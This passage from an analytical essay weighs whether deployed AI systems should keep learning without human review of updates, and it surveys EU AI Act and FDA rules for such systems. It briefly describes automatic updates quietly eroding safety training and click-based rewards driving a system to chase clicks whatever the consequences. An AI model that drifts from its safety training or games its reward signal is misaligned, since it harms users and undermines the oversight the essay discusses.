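Review also takes time, which delays improvements to the system. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning, and that people should not decide when the systems update. Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for a system to learn a perfect policy in advance, but the system still receives a reward after release that measures its performance. They say no fixed policy is the best available under these conditions, so the best system keeps using the reward to adapt.

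They give four reasons why a fixed policy gets worse. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation changes what a person likes. The world also changes for other reasons, as when the seasons change or machinery wears out. The people in charge change their goals. Situations also arise that never appeared in training. In a small simulation, a fixed policy for controlling a pendulum failed as friction built up in the joint, while a policy that kept learning continued to work.

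Most companies deal with this by retraining when performance falls below some limit, so performance declines slowly and jumps back up at each update. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a kind of continual learning, but object that it makes the system depend on what people know about when and how to update it. They would prefer a learner that decides this itself.

Lyft is their best example. In 2021 it released what it describes as the first documented ride-matching program to keep learning from its own results after release. The program constantly updated its estimates of how valuable different matches would be. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, bringing in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue, and riders waited less. These are Lyft's own figures, but it did run experiments on the live service. Demand for rides can change within an hour when a concert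 ends, so a program that waited for a person to approve each adjustment would have missed much of the benefit.

For slower changes, the delay from reviewing updates does less harm than argued. Suppose a bank agent's success rate falls steadily by one percentage point a month, and each update restores it. With monthly updates, the average loss is half a point. A three-day review makes every version three days older, which adds 0.1 point to the loss. Weekly updates with a one-day review reduce the average loss to 0.15 point, while daily updates without review would reduce it to about 0.02. Weekly updates therefore give the bank most of the benefit of daily ones, and a person can still review each version. If something changes suddenly, such as a rule about disputes, the bank can add it to the agent's written instructions the same day.

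Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by rightly pointing out that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because it gets worse or needs people to repair it, and both carry risks. But a fixed policy usually gets worse gradually as the world changes, and the company still has its test results for that exact version. An automatic update can introduce a new fault overnight, including a loss of safety training that doesn't show up in the reward.

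Their case also depends, as they acknowledge, on a reward that the company can trust. Their examples of reliable feedback include completed rides, which are close to what Lyft, the driver and the rider all want, and click-through rates, the share of people who click on what they see. But a click is closer to a thumbs-up than to a completed ride, and an automatic updater would keep training the system to get more clicks, whatever the consequences.

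Behdin and colleagues recommend several controls that cautious companies use. They want developers to monitor a learning system for drift and broken safety limits, and to keep a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves. Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments before it released its program everywhere, and Cursor, their other commercial example, tests each checkpoint before release. However, they also suggest treating checkpoints as continually evolving rather than as separate versions. A company that did this could switch to a fallback, but would find it hard to tell which change had caused the problem or to restore the previous day's system.

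Automatic updating therefore seems reasonable when the reward measures what people want, the system does one narrow job, and a bad update does little harm before somebody can reverse it. Lyft's program meets these conditions fairly well, but a bank agent that can cancel cards does not. A company can also apply small updates automatically if they stay within agreed limits and send the rest to a person for review. Regulators in Europe and the United States have settled on a similar approach.

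### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The bank's agent for disputed charges would probably not count as high-risk, but a learning system that scored customers for credit would. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

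A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act's definition, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers changes after release that were not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affect the system's compliance with the Act or change its intended purpose. Article 43(4), as reproduced by myctrl.tools, makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, on the European Commission's website, the assessment must also have covered these changes.

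For the credit-scoring system, the provider might plan to retrain the model every month on customers' loan repayment records, using the same information about each applicant. It might release an update only if accuracy stayed within a set range and did not fall for any group of applicants. Updates within this plan should not need a new assessment. Training on customers' chat messages or selling the system for pricing insurance would fall outside the plan. The exception suits a system with one measurable job better than a general chatbot, because providers would find it much harder to predict what a chatbot will learn from its users' comments.

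Three other articles cover the system while it is in use. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias. The experiments with doctors suggest that awareness alone won't protect overseers from this bias. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from. A credit model creates this risk whenever it rejects people, because the provider never finds out whether they would have repaid. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing information on the system's performance throughout its life.

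None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight, automatic logging and conformity assessment among the postponed duties. The delay leaves time to settle what counts as a substantial modification. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

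The United States has a similar arrangement for medical software. Normally, a company that makes a significant change to an approved device has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has let the company include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

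In its December 2024 guidance for AI software, the FDA asks for three things in the plan. The company describes each change it intends to make. It sets out how it will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the test results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. A maker of software that detects irregular heartbeats could plan to retrain it on recordings from new sensor models, and to release the new version only if it missed no more cases than the old one. The maker could not use the plan to make the software diagnose a different disease.

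Under both systems, the authorities control updates mainly through the rules for making them, so weak rules can let harmful updates through. For example, a plan that set a standard only for average accuracy across patients would allow an update that helped most patients and harmed a few. The FDA at least reads the plan before the product goes on sale, while most European providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own plans.

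Systems outside these categories have no such plan to follow, and rules based on a model's size may miss them too. The Mint column cites an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model with one billion weights wrote its own training notes and went from solving none of a set of puzzles to over 70%. Regulators often use the computing power spent on training as a rough measure of what a model can do, so a small model that kept learning could outgrow its category unnoticed. The columnist proposes making developers build safeguards that survive further learning, then holding businesses that train the model on their own work liable for any harm, however careful they had been. This would give the bank a strong reason to test its updates. But the bank can't inspect how the developer trained the original model, and if an update weakens a safeguard that the developer described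 as durable, it is hard to see why the bank alone should pay.
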